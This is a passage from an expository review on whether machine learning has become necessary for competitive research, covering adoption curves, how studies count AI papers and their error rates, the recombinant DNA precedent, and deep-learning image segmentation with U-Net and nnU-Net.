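# Has machine learning become a requirement for competitive research? Evidence from imaging, protein structure, clinical trials and the digital humanities

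## What would it mean for AI to be required in research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that learn from data to make predictions, sort things into classes or produce text. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, traces its use in science back to programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables. Specialised systems that learn from examples appeared in several sciences from the 1990s, and most disciplines now use AI in some form. SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), an evidence review by European academies for the European Commission, describes AI as "becoming an indispensable tool for extracting knowledge from experimental data". The passage concerns astronomy, particle physics and quantum physics, where a single experiment can produce vast amounts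 of data. Whether AI is also becoming indispensable to historians or clinicians, or even to every astronomer, depends on what the tools do and on what "indispensable" means.

Machine learning methods fit a model to example data instead of following rules written by hand. In the most common form, a researcher supplies examples labelled with the right answers, and the program adjusts the model's numerical settings until its outputs come close to those answers. The researcher then applies the model to unlabelled cases. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used such a model to identify which of more than 3 million articles from 1980 to 2019 mainly contributed a new method. Their share rose from about 20% to 40%.

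A neural network is a type of machine-learning model made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. An astronomer can train a network on galaxy pictures that people have labelled as spiral or elliptical, then use it to label the rest.

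Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The layers learn useful features from the data (in pictures, edges, then shapes, then objects), so researchers do not have to specify those features in advance. Deep learning dominates image analysis and underlies AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

A large language model is a deep-learning model trained on a large amount of text, usually by predicting what comes next, that can write, code, transcribe and answer questions. Current models are based on the transformer, a 2017 network design that weighs how strongly each part of a text bears on every other part. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) uses a language model to extract and classify the methods reported in research abstracts. It defines "AI adoption" as the use of an AI method in the research and "AI engagement" as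 the appearance of any of 60 AI-related terms, so a paper about public attitudes to chatbots can count as engagement without counting as adoption.

### How a method spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a method through a population over time. It often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

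Here s(t) is the share of researchers, or of papers, that use the method at time t. L is the ceiling where the share levels off. The growth rate k sets the steepness, and t0 is the midpoint, when the share reaches half of L and grows fastest. The share takes about 4/k years to climb from 12% to 88% of L.

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed across the United States and summarized the differences between districts by the curves' starting date, slope and ceiling. The use of research tools can follow a similar curve. *The Local Emergence and Global Diffusion of Research Technologies* (2010) divides the growth of papers on RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes, into a starting period from 1998 to 2002, rapid growth until 2007 and saturation in 2008 and 2009.

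Early growth gives almost no information about the ceiling, L. Suppose 0.1% of papers in each of two fields use a new method in year 0, and k is 0.5 in both, so use at first grows by about 65% a year. The ceiling is 10% of papers in one field and 80% in the other.

| Year | Share of papers, ceiling 10% | Share of papers, ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 0.69% | 0.73% |
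| 10 | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 9.5% | 55.5% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 77.2% |

An observer who checked 10,000 papers from each field in year 4 would find about 69 users in one and 73 in the other, a difference well within chance, even though one method is heading for a niche and the other for near-universal use. This happens because the curve is almost exactly exponential far below the ceiling, so a higher L with a later t0 gives nearly the same numbers as a lower L with an earlier t0.

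Statisticians face this problem whenever they fit the curve to real data. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data covered only the early and middle stages of growth. Theodore Modis reports in his section of the review *Forecasting* (2020) that some forecasters trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint, and that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. A fitted logistic curve may therefore level off too soon, whereas a simple exponential projection overshoots.

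The ceiling on adoption also depends on where the method is worth using. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) showed that by 1959 nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt was planted with hybrid seed, while the share in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had settled at roughly 30 to 60%. Yields there were low and variable, and on the poorer land hybrid seed did not repay its cost. Better hybrids could raise the ceiling later. The use of machine learning may likewise settle at different levels in different research fields, and those levels may change as the tools improve or become cheaper.

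### Common use and necessity

Even if every researcher used a method, that would not show that they need it. They may use it because it saves time, because it comes with the software they already have or because colleagues expect it. A survey on research software, an older and broader technology, gives some idea of the gap between use and need. Hettrick (2014), in *It's impossible to conduct research without software*, reported answers from 417 researchers at 15 research-intensive British universities. About 92% used research software, defined as software that generates, processes or analyses results for publication, but only about 70% said that their work would not be practical without it. By their own account, then, roughly a quarter of the users could have worked without it. The response rate was 3%, and people interested in software were probably more likely to reply, so both percentages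 may be too high. The survey also asked whether work without software would be practical, and "not practical" is a weaker condition than the "impossible" in the title.

Figures on AI can also mislead because a method may be used in almost every field but in few papers within each. *From inference to prediction* (2026) cites a study which found that AI had entered more than 98% of 333 research fields by 2021. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) measured only the share of papers that used or customised a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can reuse. In 2024 that share was 38% in linguistics, the highest of any field, and 4.3% in engineering, so most papers in every field did not use one. But a low share does not show that the method is dispensable, since the few papers that use it may address problems that no other method can handle.

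### Four senses of "required"

People who call AI a requirement may be making any of four claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

One kind of requirement is a performance requirement, which exists when work done without machine learning is clearly worse by the field's own measure. To test for it, researchers would analyse the same data with and without machine learning and score the results on an accepted measure, using cases that played no part in building either method. The comparison must include the strongest method that doesn't use machine learning, run by people who know how to use it, because outperforming a weak or badly run alternative proves little. The claim would be refuted if the two methods performed equally well, or if machine learning's advantage disappeared on another laboratory's data or was too small to change any conclusion.

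Whether machine learning outperforms other methods can depend on the measure used to compare them. *From inference to prediction* notes that linear models are easier to interpret but often predict less well than deep learning. Researchers estimating how much a drug lowers blood pressure may have no use for the better predictor.

A scale requirement exists when there are too many data to analyse at an affordable cost without machine learning. The evidence for one is largely arithmetic. At one minute per paper, the 3 million articles that Krauss and colleagues classified would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 29 years of full-time work. Whether a study of those articles needs machine learning also depends on its question. A random sample of 10,000 papers, about a month's reading, would give the overall share of methods papers to within about one percentage point. Split over 40 years, the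 sample would contain 250 papers a year, with a margin of about six points, which is still enough to see a rise from 20% to 40%. It would not be enough to detect, as the full analysis did, that growth among the 1% most-cited papers accelerated sharply between 1988 and 1991. To confirm a scale requirement, researchers have to show that neither sampling, volunteers nor ordinary rule-based software can answer the question.

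A career requirement exists when researchers without the method lose publications, posts or grants to those who have it. This is hard to establish because AI users may publish more than their colleagues for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, people who adopt new methods early may already have had larger laboratories or more money, which is called a selection effect. Stronger evidence would come from a study that followed similar researchers over time and found that their careers diverged only after some of them adopted the method. Evidence that reviewers or hiring committees mark down otherwise equal candidates who lack it would also support the claim. A gap that predates adoption would count against the claim, as would non-users continuing to win posts and grants at the same rate.

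Finally, a formal requirement exists when a funder, employer, regulator or journal demands the method. The evidence is the wording of a document, such as a grant call, job advertisement or guideline. The word "must" confirms a requirement for everyone the document covers, but "may" or "we welcome" does not. A funding programme reserved for AI projects binds only those who apply to it. An unwritten expectation among reviewers, however strong, belongs with the career requirement.

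These claims can be true independently of each other. A method may win every contest without anyone losing a job for not using it, if journals keep accepting work done without it. A funder may also require a method before anyone has shown that it gives better results.

Researchers can also depend on AI indirectly, without running any themselves, and counts of AI adoption miss this. A biologist who downloads a structure that AlphaFold predicted depends on deep learning, even if every experiment in the laboratory is conventional. So does a historian of science who quotes the adoption rates in *When AI Meets Science*, since a language model processed the abstracts behind them. A study depends on AI in this way if its conclusion would not stand without the AI-made material. Researchers who rely on such material also inherit its errors. The classifier that Krauss and colleagues built was more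 than 93% accurate, but an error rate of just under 7% would put some 200,000 of 3 million papers in the wrong class.

### An earlier case: recombinant DNA

Cancer research went through a comparable change when it adopted recombinant DNA techniques, which involve cutting DNA, joining pieces from different species and copying the result in bacteria. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Fujimura used interviews, documents and laboratory observation to describe how the techniques spread.

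Techniques for manipulating DNA were indispensable for molecular biological research on human cancer. Nobody could do such research until the mid-1970s, because molecular biologists had worked on simple organisms such as bacteria and could not manipulate the DNA of human cells. But most cancer research was of other kinds. Clinical and epidemiological work with no tie to molecular methods continued throughout, and an epidemiologist comparing cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers did not need a cloned gene. The US National Institutes of Health spent $16.3 million on cancer projects that involved genetic manipulation in 1977 and $194.4 million in 1987. Even if the National Cancer Institute had paid for every one of the 1987 projects, they would have taken only about 15% of its $1.3 billion budget that year.

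The techniques spread well beyond the people who had first needed them as they became cheap and routine. An automated machine for making DNA came out in 1981, a standard laboratory manual followed in 1982, and companies sold the materials by mail order. Career prospects also drew researchers in. A graduate student who left cellular immunology to study oncogenes, genes that can turn a cell cancerous, recalled his professor telling him, "There's the funding, go for it." Fujimura concludes that by 1984 researchers were joining "primarily because it was a bandwagon". Interviews are good evidence of what scientists expected to help them, but weaker evidence of a career requirement, because they do not show how those who stayed out would have fared.

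The number of papers that mention a technique may be a poor measure of how many use it. *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS* tracked words in titles and abstracts over a century and found that the use of "restriction", a word associated with the enzymes that cut DNA, rose and then declined rapidly. Geneticists may have kept using the technique but found it too ordinary to mention in an abstract. A plateau in the number of abstracts that mention machine learning could have the same explanation.

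## How fast has machine learning spread across the sciences?

Machine learning has spread quickly from a very low base. By 2024 researchers in every broad branch of science and scholarship were using it, and its share of papers was still climbing in almost every field. Judging by their abstracts, though, most papers did not use it. Estimates of the share differ a good deal because researchers disagree about what counts as AI, where in a paper to look for it and which papers to include in the total.

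Nobody keeps a register of the methods scientists use, so every large-scale estimate comes from a computer search of the text of papers, usually only the title and abstract.

### How researchers count AI papers

The simplest approach is to compile a list of keywords, such as "neural network", and count every paper that contains at least one. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat and works on papers from any decade, but keywords can have several meanings. *Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) left "ML" off its list because it can also stand for millilitre. *From inference to prediction* ignored "neural network" in neuroscience, where it may refer to a real brain, and "GPT" in pharmacology, where it is the name of a liver enzyme. A list also misses any method its compilers did not think of, and it can't distinguish a paper that uses neural networks from one that criticises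 them.

The lists also differ in what they count as AI. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) searched for 203 terms, including "image processing" and "virtual reality", which matched about 579,000 and 192,000 papers. *From inference to prediction* counts linear and logistic regression as machine learning, whereas *When AI Meets Science* treats both as ordinary statistics and also puts principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few, on its non-AI list. Yet principal component analysis is among the most common "AI methods" in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million natural-science papers. Two counts can therefore differ widely because of their definitions alone.

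A trained classifier, which learns from papers already labelled "AI" or "not AI", does not need a fixed list. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, trained one on preprints from an online archive that sorts papers by subject, using those in four AI-related categories as positive examples. A classifier can recognise an AI paper that contains none of the expected phrases, but it also reproduces the definition of AI used in its training labels. Hao and colleagues' classifier, for instance, accepts papers in which AI is only the topic. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared it with a language model instructed to count AI only when it served as a method. The language model rejected 20% of the papers that the classifier had accepted.

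Researchers judge these tools by precision, the share of flagged papers that are AI papers, and recall, the share of all AI papers that the tool flags. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is low if either rate is low. For measuring adoption, the ratio of recall to precision matters more, because a tool will count 100 × recall / precision papers for every 100 real AI papers.

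*An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (Lu, Tang and Zhou, 2023) compared three tools on the same 4,000 hand-labelled articles. The last column below shows the ratio applied to its results.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Papers counted per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database's own "Artificial Intelligence" category | 0.934 | 0.325 | 0.482 | 35 |
| Detailed keyword search | 0.980 | 0.669 | 0.795 | 68 |
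| Trained classifier combined with keywords | 0.915 | 0.973 | 0.943 | 106 |

Nearly all the papers the keyword search found were relevant, but it missed a third of the relevant papers. Its recall may be even lower, because all 4,000 articles came from a pool gathered by a broad keyword search. A total can also be nearly right even when many papers are wrongly included. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) estimates a precision of about 0.83 and a recall of about 0.87 for its own method. At those rates, the total would be only about 5% too high, even though one in six of the papers counted did not belong.

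The newest approach uses language models to identify the role AI plays in a paper. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) first find candidate papers with keywords and a trained filter. They then sort these papers into those that develop AI, adapt it to a problem, apply it as a ready-made tool or merely discuss it, and drop the last group. Earlier studies could not distinguish these uses from mere discussion, so their figures describe AI engagement (any mention) rather than AI adoption (use in the research).

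### Sixty years of mentions

The earlier count that covers the longest period is by Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*. They searched 137 million peer-reviewed publications from 1960 to 2021 for 214 phrases that OECD expert groups had drawn up. AI-related work made up 0.02% of publications in 1960 and stayed below 1% until 1995. Its share reached 3% by 2017 and was 5.3% for 2017 to 2021. More than half of the AI publications appeared in those last five years.

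The claim that AI has entered more than 98% of 333 research fields also comes from this study. A field counted if it had any AI-related publications. By that standard, AI had reached over half of all fields in 1972 and over 80% in 1986, when it accounted for less than 1% of publications.

Hajkowicz and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that would be 0 if every field produced the same number of AI publications and 1 if a single field produced them all. It fell from 0.91 in 1960 to 0.72 in 1980, then stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 for four decades. AI publishing grew in nearly every field in that time, but fastest in computer science, so the imbalance hardly changed. In 2021 AI-related work made up 25.7% of publications in computer science, 11.3% in engineering, 7.0% in physics and astronomy, 2.7% in medicine and 1.2% in nursing.

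Duede and colleagues looked at about 77 million papers in 20 fields from 1985 to 2022. They built a list of AI terms by starting with a few obvious ones, using a language-processing program to find words that appear in similar contexts, and asking AI experts to prune the result. The share of papers with at least one of these terms in the abstract grew by 1,293%, reaching nearly 9% in 2022. Almost all of this growth came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year.

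Duede and colleagues also found that AI papers became more evenly distributed across journals in every field, especially in the last decade, so the growth was not confined to a few specialist journals. At the same time, AI papers in most fields became less similar to the other papers in their field in vocabulary and subject matter, and in many fields they became more similar to computer science papers. Duede and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish papers that use AI from papers that develop or discuss it.

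### AI use in 227 million works

*When AI Meets Science*, by Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, is the broadest attempt so far to count works that use machine learning rather than just mention it. The team started with about 266 million works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, and kept the articles, books, book chapters, dissertations and preprints from 1960 to 2024 that had abstracts of at least 200 characters. This left 227,854,643 works.

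A small open language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, then processed each abstract in two steps. It first copied, word for word, the sentences that describe the study's methods. Then, given only those sentences, it listed the methods and indicated whether any was an AI method. Splitting the task excludes many papers that mention AI only in passing, because the first step should leave out an opening remark about the promise of deep learning. The team repeated the work with two other versions of the instructions to see whether the trends depended on the wording.

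To check the results, five people coded 911 abstracts by hand, with three people coding each abstract. They agreed on whether the methods were AI in only about 75% of cases, so part of the uncertainty comes from the concept of AI rather than the model. Measured against the final agreed labels, the model had a precision of 85.8%, a recall of 97.9% and an F1 score of 91.4%. Those labels came from reconciling the coders' answers with the model's, which may slightly inflate these scores. Against the coders' own agreed answers, precision was 83.0% and recall 96.2%. Typical errors included reviews that discuss AI without using it, and unrelated phrases such as "artificial limb".

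The paper reports 6.7% false negatives and 0.88% false positives, and argues from these rates that it is unlikely to overstate adoption. The two figures appear to be swapped, because the model's precision is lower than its recall, which means it wrongly included more papers than it missed. About one in seven of the papers counted as using AI probably does not use it.

The recall figure is also probably too high. The team drew about a third of the sample from abstracts that the model had classed as AI, far more than their share of the literature. The other abstracts make up much more of the full collection, so even a low miss rate among them leaves out many AI papers. If the model classes 5% of papers as AI and overlooks AI in 1% of the rest, it misses about one AI paper for every five it counts. The two kinds of error may roughly cancel out, but the check is too small to show whether they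 do.

In 2024, among works whose abstracts report any method, the share using AI was:

- 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering
- 4.4% in the life sciences
- 3.8% in the health sciences
- 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities

Each of these averages covers a wide range. Computer science, which the paper places in the physical sciences, was at 23.5%. Chemistry and materials science had the lowest shares in that domain, but they were still above most fields in the other three. Neuroscience led the life sciences with 10%, while ecology was below 1%. Business and management reached 5.7%, but education and the arts and humanities were also below 1%. The health sciences were more uniform, with most fields between 3% and 4% and cardiology highest at 5.4%.

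Growth was much more widespread than current levels of use suggest. AI use began a sustained rise in the physical sciences in the late 1980s and took off there around 2015, about a year before it did in the other domains. Between 2005 and 2024, the share rose at least fourfold in every field except control and systems engineering, an early adopter where it nearly tripled. It rose about twentyfold in medicine, or roughly 17% a year, and twelvefold in the arts and humanities. Recent growth was exponential except in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, energy research. Since most shares are still small, it is hard to tell from these trends where adoption will level off.

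### What sets AI papers apart

AI papers cluster in fewer topics than other papers in the same field. *When AI Meets Science* finds that in most fields, the five most common topics make up a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points larger than their share of other papers. Papers that use non-AI methods and papers that report no method do not differ from each other in this way, so the clustering seems to be particular to AI.

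Between a third and a half of the AI works also mention older linear models, such as linear or logistic regression, compared with about a quarter of the works that use other methods. The paper interprets this as a sign that AI has changed research methods less than its growth implies. The abstracts alone cannot rule out another explanation, that many researchers run a regression as a benchmark for their machine-learning model.

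AI papers also attract more citations. In every field except education, more than half received at least one citation within three years, and in most fields they were over 20 percentage points more likely to do so than papers without a reported method. The evidence does not establish that this advantage is "unwarranted", as the abstract calls it, because the comparison adjusts for a publication's type, year and language but not for its quality, team size or authors' reputation.

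Journals also retract AI papers more often than other papers in many fields, especially those that borrow AI methods instead of developing them. Dentistry had the smallest clear gap in the health sciences, with 0.92 retractions per 1,000 AI papers against 0.44 per 1,000 others. The social sciences and humanities had the widest gaps, with a figure of 12.3 per 1,000 in education. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI papers had the highest rate in only 4 of 17 fields.

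The ranking of countries depends on how adoption is measured. North America, northern and western Europe and Australia produce the most AI papers per person, but AI papers make up the largest share of national output in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria, including India. Rich countries publish a lot in every field, so their many AI papers are a smaller share of their total. Sub-Saharan Africa produces few AI papers per person in all four domains.

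### The same papers, read in full

Abstracts are short, so a biologist who used a neural network to count cells may mention it only in the methods section. To see how much this matters, the Barcelona team ran a similar classification on the methods sections of 347,522 articles published from 2003 to 2024 in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that covers all the sciences. They then compared the results with those from the abstracts.

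The abstracts yielded 7,202 AI papers, or 2.1%. The full texts of the same articles yielded 26,390, or 7.6%.

| *PLOS ONE* articles | AI use found in abstracts | AI use found in full texts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Medical sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| All, up to 2019 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
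| All, 2020 to 2024 | 4.6% | 12.4% |

The direction of the difference is plausible and suggests that the 2024 shares are too low, but it would be wrong to multiply every abstract-based estimate by 3.6. *PLOS ONE* publishes mostly empirical and quantitative work, in which AI is probably more common than elsewhere. The team also did not check the accuracy of the full-text results, and long methods sections create more chances for false matches.

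The last two rows also show that the measured speed of adoption depends on whether AI papers are identified from abstracts or full texts. Between the two periods, the abstract-based share grew 4.2 times, while the full-text share grew 2.2 times. *When AI Meets Science* concludes that the time trends are consistent, which is true of their direction but not of their rates. Abstracts identified only a fifth as many AI papers as full texts did in the earlier period, but more than a third as many in the later one. Part of the apparent boom may therefore come from researchers becoming more willing to mention AI in their abstracts. If they stop mentioning it once the methods become routine, as geneticists may have done with restriction enzymes, abstract-based counts will understate growth.

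### A share of what?

The choice of denominator can change the measured share of AI papers as much as the search method does. *When AI Meets Science* divides the number of AI papers by the number of works that report any method, because a purely theoretical essay has no data to use AI on. In 2024 only about half of all works in each domain reported a method, so dividing by all works would lower the share from 10.7% to about 5% in the physical sciences and engineering, and from 2.8% to about 1.4% in the social sciences and humanities. The higher figures are better for describing how empirical researchers work, and the lower ones for measuring how much of the whole literature involves AI.

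Estimates also depend on how a field is defined. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute, found that 5.8% of physical-science publications in 2025 were AI-related. This is well below the 10.7% above, although it covers a later year, partly because the report's "physical sciences" include physics, chemistry and mathematics but leave out computer science and most engineering. Across the natural sciences, it counted about 80,150 AI publications in 2025, up 26% from 2024.

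| Source | Period | What counts as AI | Share of what | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hajkowicz and colleagues | 2017–2021 | Any of 214 phrases in the title, abstract or keywords | All peer-reviewed publications | 5.3% |
| Duede and colleagues | 2022 | Any listed term in the abstract | Papers with an English abstract in 20 fields | Nearly 9% |
| *From inference to prediction* | 1990–2025 | Any of 255 terms in the title or abstract, including linear and logistic regression | All publications in the field | Computer science 15%, engineering 6%, medicine 3% |
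| *When AI Meets Science* | 2024 | AI among the methods in the abstract | Works that report a method | 2.8% to 10.7%, by domain |
| *When AI Meets Science* | 2003–2024 | AI among the methods in the abstract | *PLOS ONE* articles | 2.1% |
| *When AI Meets Science* | 2003–2024 | AI among the methods in the full text | *PLOS ONE* articles | 7.6% |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | AI-related publications | Natural-science publications in the Web of Science database | 6.8% |

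These rows do not form a time series. The drop from nearly 9% in 2022 to 6.8% in 2025, for example, reflects different definitions and sets of papers. Growth rates are meaningful only within a single source, and even there a change in what authors put in their abstracts can distort them.

### Low shares and necessity

The figures rule out the broadest version of the claim that research now requires AI. Nearly 88% of *PLOS ONE* articles from 2020 to 2024 reported no AI method, even in their full texts, so publication in general did not depend on using it. The counts do not show whether researchers needed AI to publish in the most selective journals or to win grants and permanent posts.

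The share of papers also understates the share of researchers who use AI. If a scientist publishes five papers, each with an independent 10% chance of involving AI, the chance that at least one does is 41%. In practice, the same people tend to write AI papers repeatedly, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10%. The counts also omit indirect dependence on AI and the use of chatbots to polish prose.

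The 10% share in neuroscience could mean that one paper in ten uses AI whatever the topic, or that everyone working on a tenth of the topics uses it and nobody else does. AI would look optional in the first case, but in the second it might be indispensable to some neuroscientists and irrelevant to the rest. AI papers cluster in a few topics, which suggests that neuroscience is some way towards the second case, although researchers may also crowd into a topic because it has plentiful data or is in fashion. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at particular kinds of data and at what happens when someone tries to analyse them without machine learning.

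## Can large image collections be analysed without machine learning?

Some large image collections can be analysed with software that follows fixed rules. Such software still counts well-separated cells and picks out stars against a dark sky, and the results are good enough for many studies. Where objects touch, fade into the background or vary in shape, deep learning has largely replaced those rules, and almost every team that enters a contest on medical or microscope images uses it. A few collections, such as the images of a complete fly brain, are so large that doing the software's work by hand would take centuries of work.

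In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, Noble (2026) looks back on nearly thirty years in medical image analysis and notes that programs first matched people at recognising objects, on average, only a little over a decade ago. She adds that the first scientists to adopt AI mostly came from fields that already had large, well-organised datasets.

### Finding, outlining, classifying and counting

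Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a drug slows the growth of cancer cells. She needs the position, outline and type (such as living or dead) of every cell in each microscope picture, as well as the total number of cells. Outlining the cells, or segmentation, is usually the hardest part, and their size, shape and number can be worked out from the outlines. Labelling each pixel "cell" or "background" is enough for some purposes, but to count cells, a program must also tell neighbouring ones apart, which is called instance segmentation.

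The simplest tool is a threshold, which counts every pixel brighter than a chosen value as cell and everything else as background. A program can choose the value automatically, for instance by finding the one that splits the pixels into two groups with the least variation inside each. Thresholding works well on glowing nuclei against a black background. It fails when the lighting is uneven, because no single value suits the whole picture, and it merges cells that touch.

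Watershed methods can separate touching cells. In a common version, the program measures how far each pixel inside a blob lies from the blob's edge and treats the result as a landscape, with the pixels furthest from the edge as the deepest points. It then floods the landscape from those points and draws a boundary wherever two pools meet. This cleanly separates two round cells that overlap slightly, with the boundary at the narrow part where they join. But a long, irregular cell may have several deep points, in which case the program will cut it into pieces.

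Researchers traditionally classified the outlined objects using measurements they expected to matter, such as area, roundness or graininess. They either wrote rules for combining these hand-designed features or trained a simple classifier on them. The second approach is already machine learning, although it doesn't use deep learning. The results of both approaches depend on whether someone thought of the right features.

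### How a U-Net labels every pixel

Most of the networks that replaced these methods are based on the design in *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), which addressed a trade-off between context and precision. A program needs to examine a wide area to tell whether a dark line is a cell's outer membrane or a structure inside the cell, but it also needs fine detail to place the line correctly. An earlier network examined a small patch around each pixel in turn, which was slow, and larger patches gave it more context but made its positions less precise.

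The U-Net processes the picture along two paths, which form the two arms of a U.

1. The contracting path begins with convolutions. A convolution slides a 3 × 3 grid of weights across the picture, multiplies the nine pixels under the grid by the weights and adds the products. The output is a map of where a small pattern, such as an edge in a certain direction, appears. The first layers produce 64 such maps.
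2. After every two convolutions the network keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height, and then doubles the number of maps. Four rounds of this turn a picture of about 512 × 512 pixels into a grid of roughly 32 × 32 with 1,024 maps. Each point on the grid now summarises a large area, so the network has information about what is there but only a rough idea of where.
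3. The expanding path reverses the process. At each step it doubles the width and height and halves the number of maps.
4. Skip connections supply the lost detail. At each level of the expanding path, the network places the maps from the same level of the contracting path alongside the enlarged ones, and two more convolutions combine them.
5. A final layer converts the 64 values at each pixel into a score for every class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable class becomes the pixel's label.

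The network learns its weights from pictures on which people have drawn the outlines, with a penalty at each pixel that grows as the predicted probability of the drawn label falls. Because the thin gaps between touching cells contain few pixels, a network could ignore them at little cost. Ronneberger and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty for each pixel by a weight:

w = w_c + 10 × exp(−(d1 + d2)² / (2 × 5²))

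Here w_c corrects for how common each class is, and d1 and d2 are the distances, in pixels, to the two nearest cells. The extra weight is about 9.2 when both distances are one pixel and close to zero when both are ten.

The design needs surprisingly few training images. One of its first tasks, finding cell membranes in the nerve cord of a fly larva, had only 30, each 512 × 512 pixels. Each image supplies more than 260,000 labelled pixels, although neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Ronneberger and colleagues also randomly stretched and bent the images and their outlines together to produce new examples that still looked like plausible tissue. Training took ten hours on a single graphics processor, and labelling a new image took less than a second.

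### Scoring an outline

The usual measure of a segmentation is the Dice score, which compares the program's outline with an expert's:

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the set of pixels that the program marks, B is the set that the expert marks, and A∩B is the set that both mark. The vertical bars mean "number of pixels in". If an expert marks 100 pixels as tumour, the program marks 120 and they share 88, the score is 2 × 88 / 220 = 0.80. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The Dice score is the F1 score applied to pixels; here, precision is 88/120 and recall is 88/100. Some contests instead use intersection over union, which divides the shared pixels by all the pixels that either the program or the expert marked. Here it gives 88/132, or 0.67, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

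The same error lowers the Dice score more for small objects than for large ones. If a program shifts a square of 10 × 10 pixels sideways by one pixel, the score is 0.90, but the same shift on a 4 × 4 square gives 0.75. The score can also stay high despite a serious mistake. If two cells of 500 pixels each are separated by a gap of 10 pixels, a program that fills in the gap scores 0.995 but reports one cell instead of two.

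### What wins the competitions

Organisers of an image-analysis competition give every team the same pictures and expert outlines to train on, then score the teams' programs on cases the teams have not seen. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) counted 249 biomedical competitions with 458 tasks between 2018 and 2023. These competitions come close to testing whether machine learning is a performance requirement, since all teams have the same data and are scored on the same measure, and they can usually choose any method.

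The U-Net became known through such contests. In a 2015 competition on tracking cells under the microscope, it reached an intersection over union of 0.92 on one set of images, against 0.83 for the runner-up. On a harder set, where the cells were almost transparent, it scored 0.78, against 0.46 for the runner-up. It also came first on the larva's membranes by the contest's main measure, though its error was still about 70 times that of a human.

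U-Net's best-known successor, nnU-Net, appeared in 2018. It changed the network very little but automated the set-up. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) describes how nnU-Net analyses a new dataset and prepares up to three versions of the U-Net, one for flat slices and two for three-dimensional scans. It trains each version five times, holding back a different fifth of the data each time, and keeps the version or combination that does best on the held-back cases. According to *++nnU-Net* (2026), nnU-Net had the highest Dice scores in most cases in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a contest with ten very different datasets, and won by a clear margin.

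By 2021 deep learning had become the norm in biomedical imaging contests. Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Biomedical image analysis competitions*, surveyed teams in contests held that year alongside two leading imaging conferences. Of the 249 respondents whose answers they analysed, 233 had used deep learning, and 84% of those solutions were based on standard network designs. The typical team spent 80 working hours on its method.

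The follow-up study, *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023), covered all 80 competitions at the two conferences to find out what distinguished the winners. Winners spent twice as large a share of their time as others did examining cases in which their program had failed. No difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but that analysis included only 22 winners. Several organisers reported that simple programs such as U-Net and nnU-Net kept beating more complicated ones. Organisers judged that 43% of the winning programs had improved on the state of the art but that only 11% of the competitions had solved the underlying problem, so deep learning could be necessary to win a competition without being good enough for clinical use.

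The choice of network matters less than many papers suggest. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, ran 19 configurations on six public datasets and found that most newer methods did not beat the original nnU-Net. Isensee helped to create nnU-Net, so the team had an interest in the result, but it tested every method with the same data splits and a common memory limit. Some of its Dice scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

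| Method | Kidney tumours | Abdominal organs |
|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Largest updated nnU-Net | 88.7 | 89.7 |
| nnFormer, a transformer | 75.9 | 81.6 |
| SwinUNETR, a transformer, set up with nnU-Net | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| SwinUNETR, set up with the rival Auto3DSeg software | 52.8 | 85.1 |

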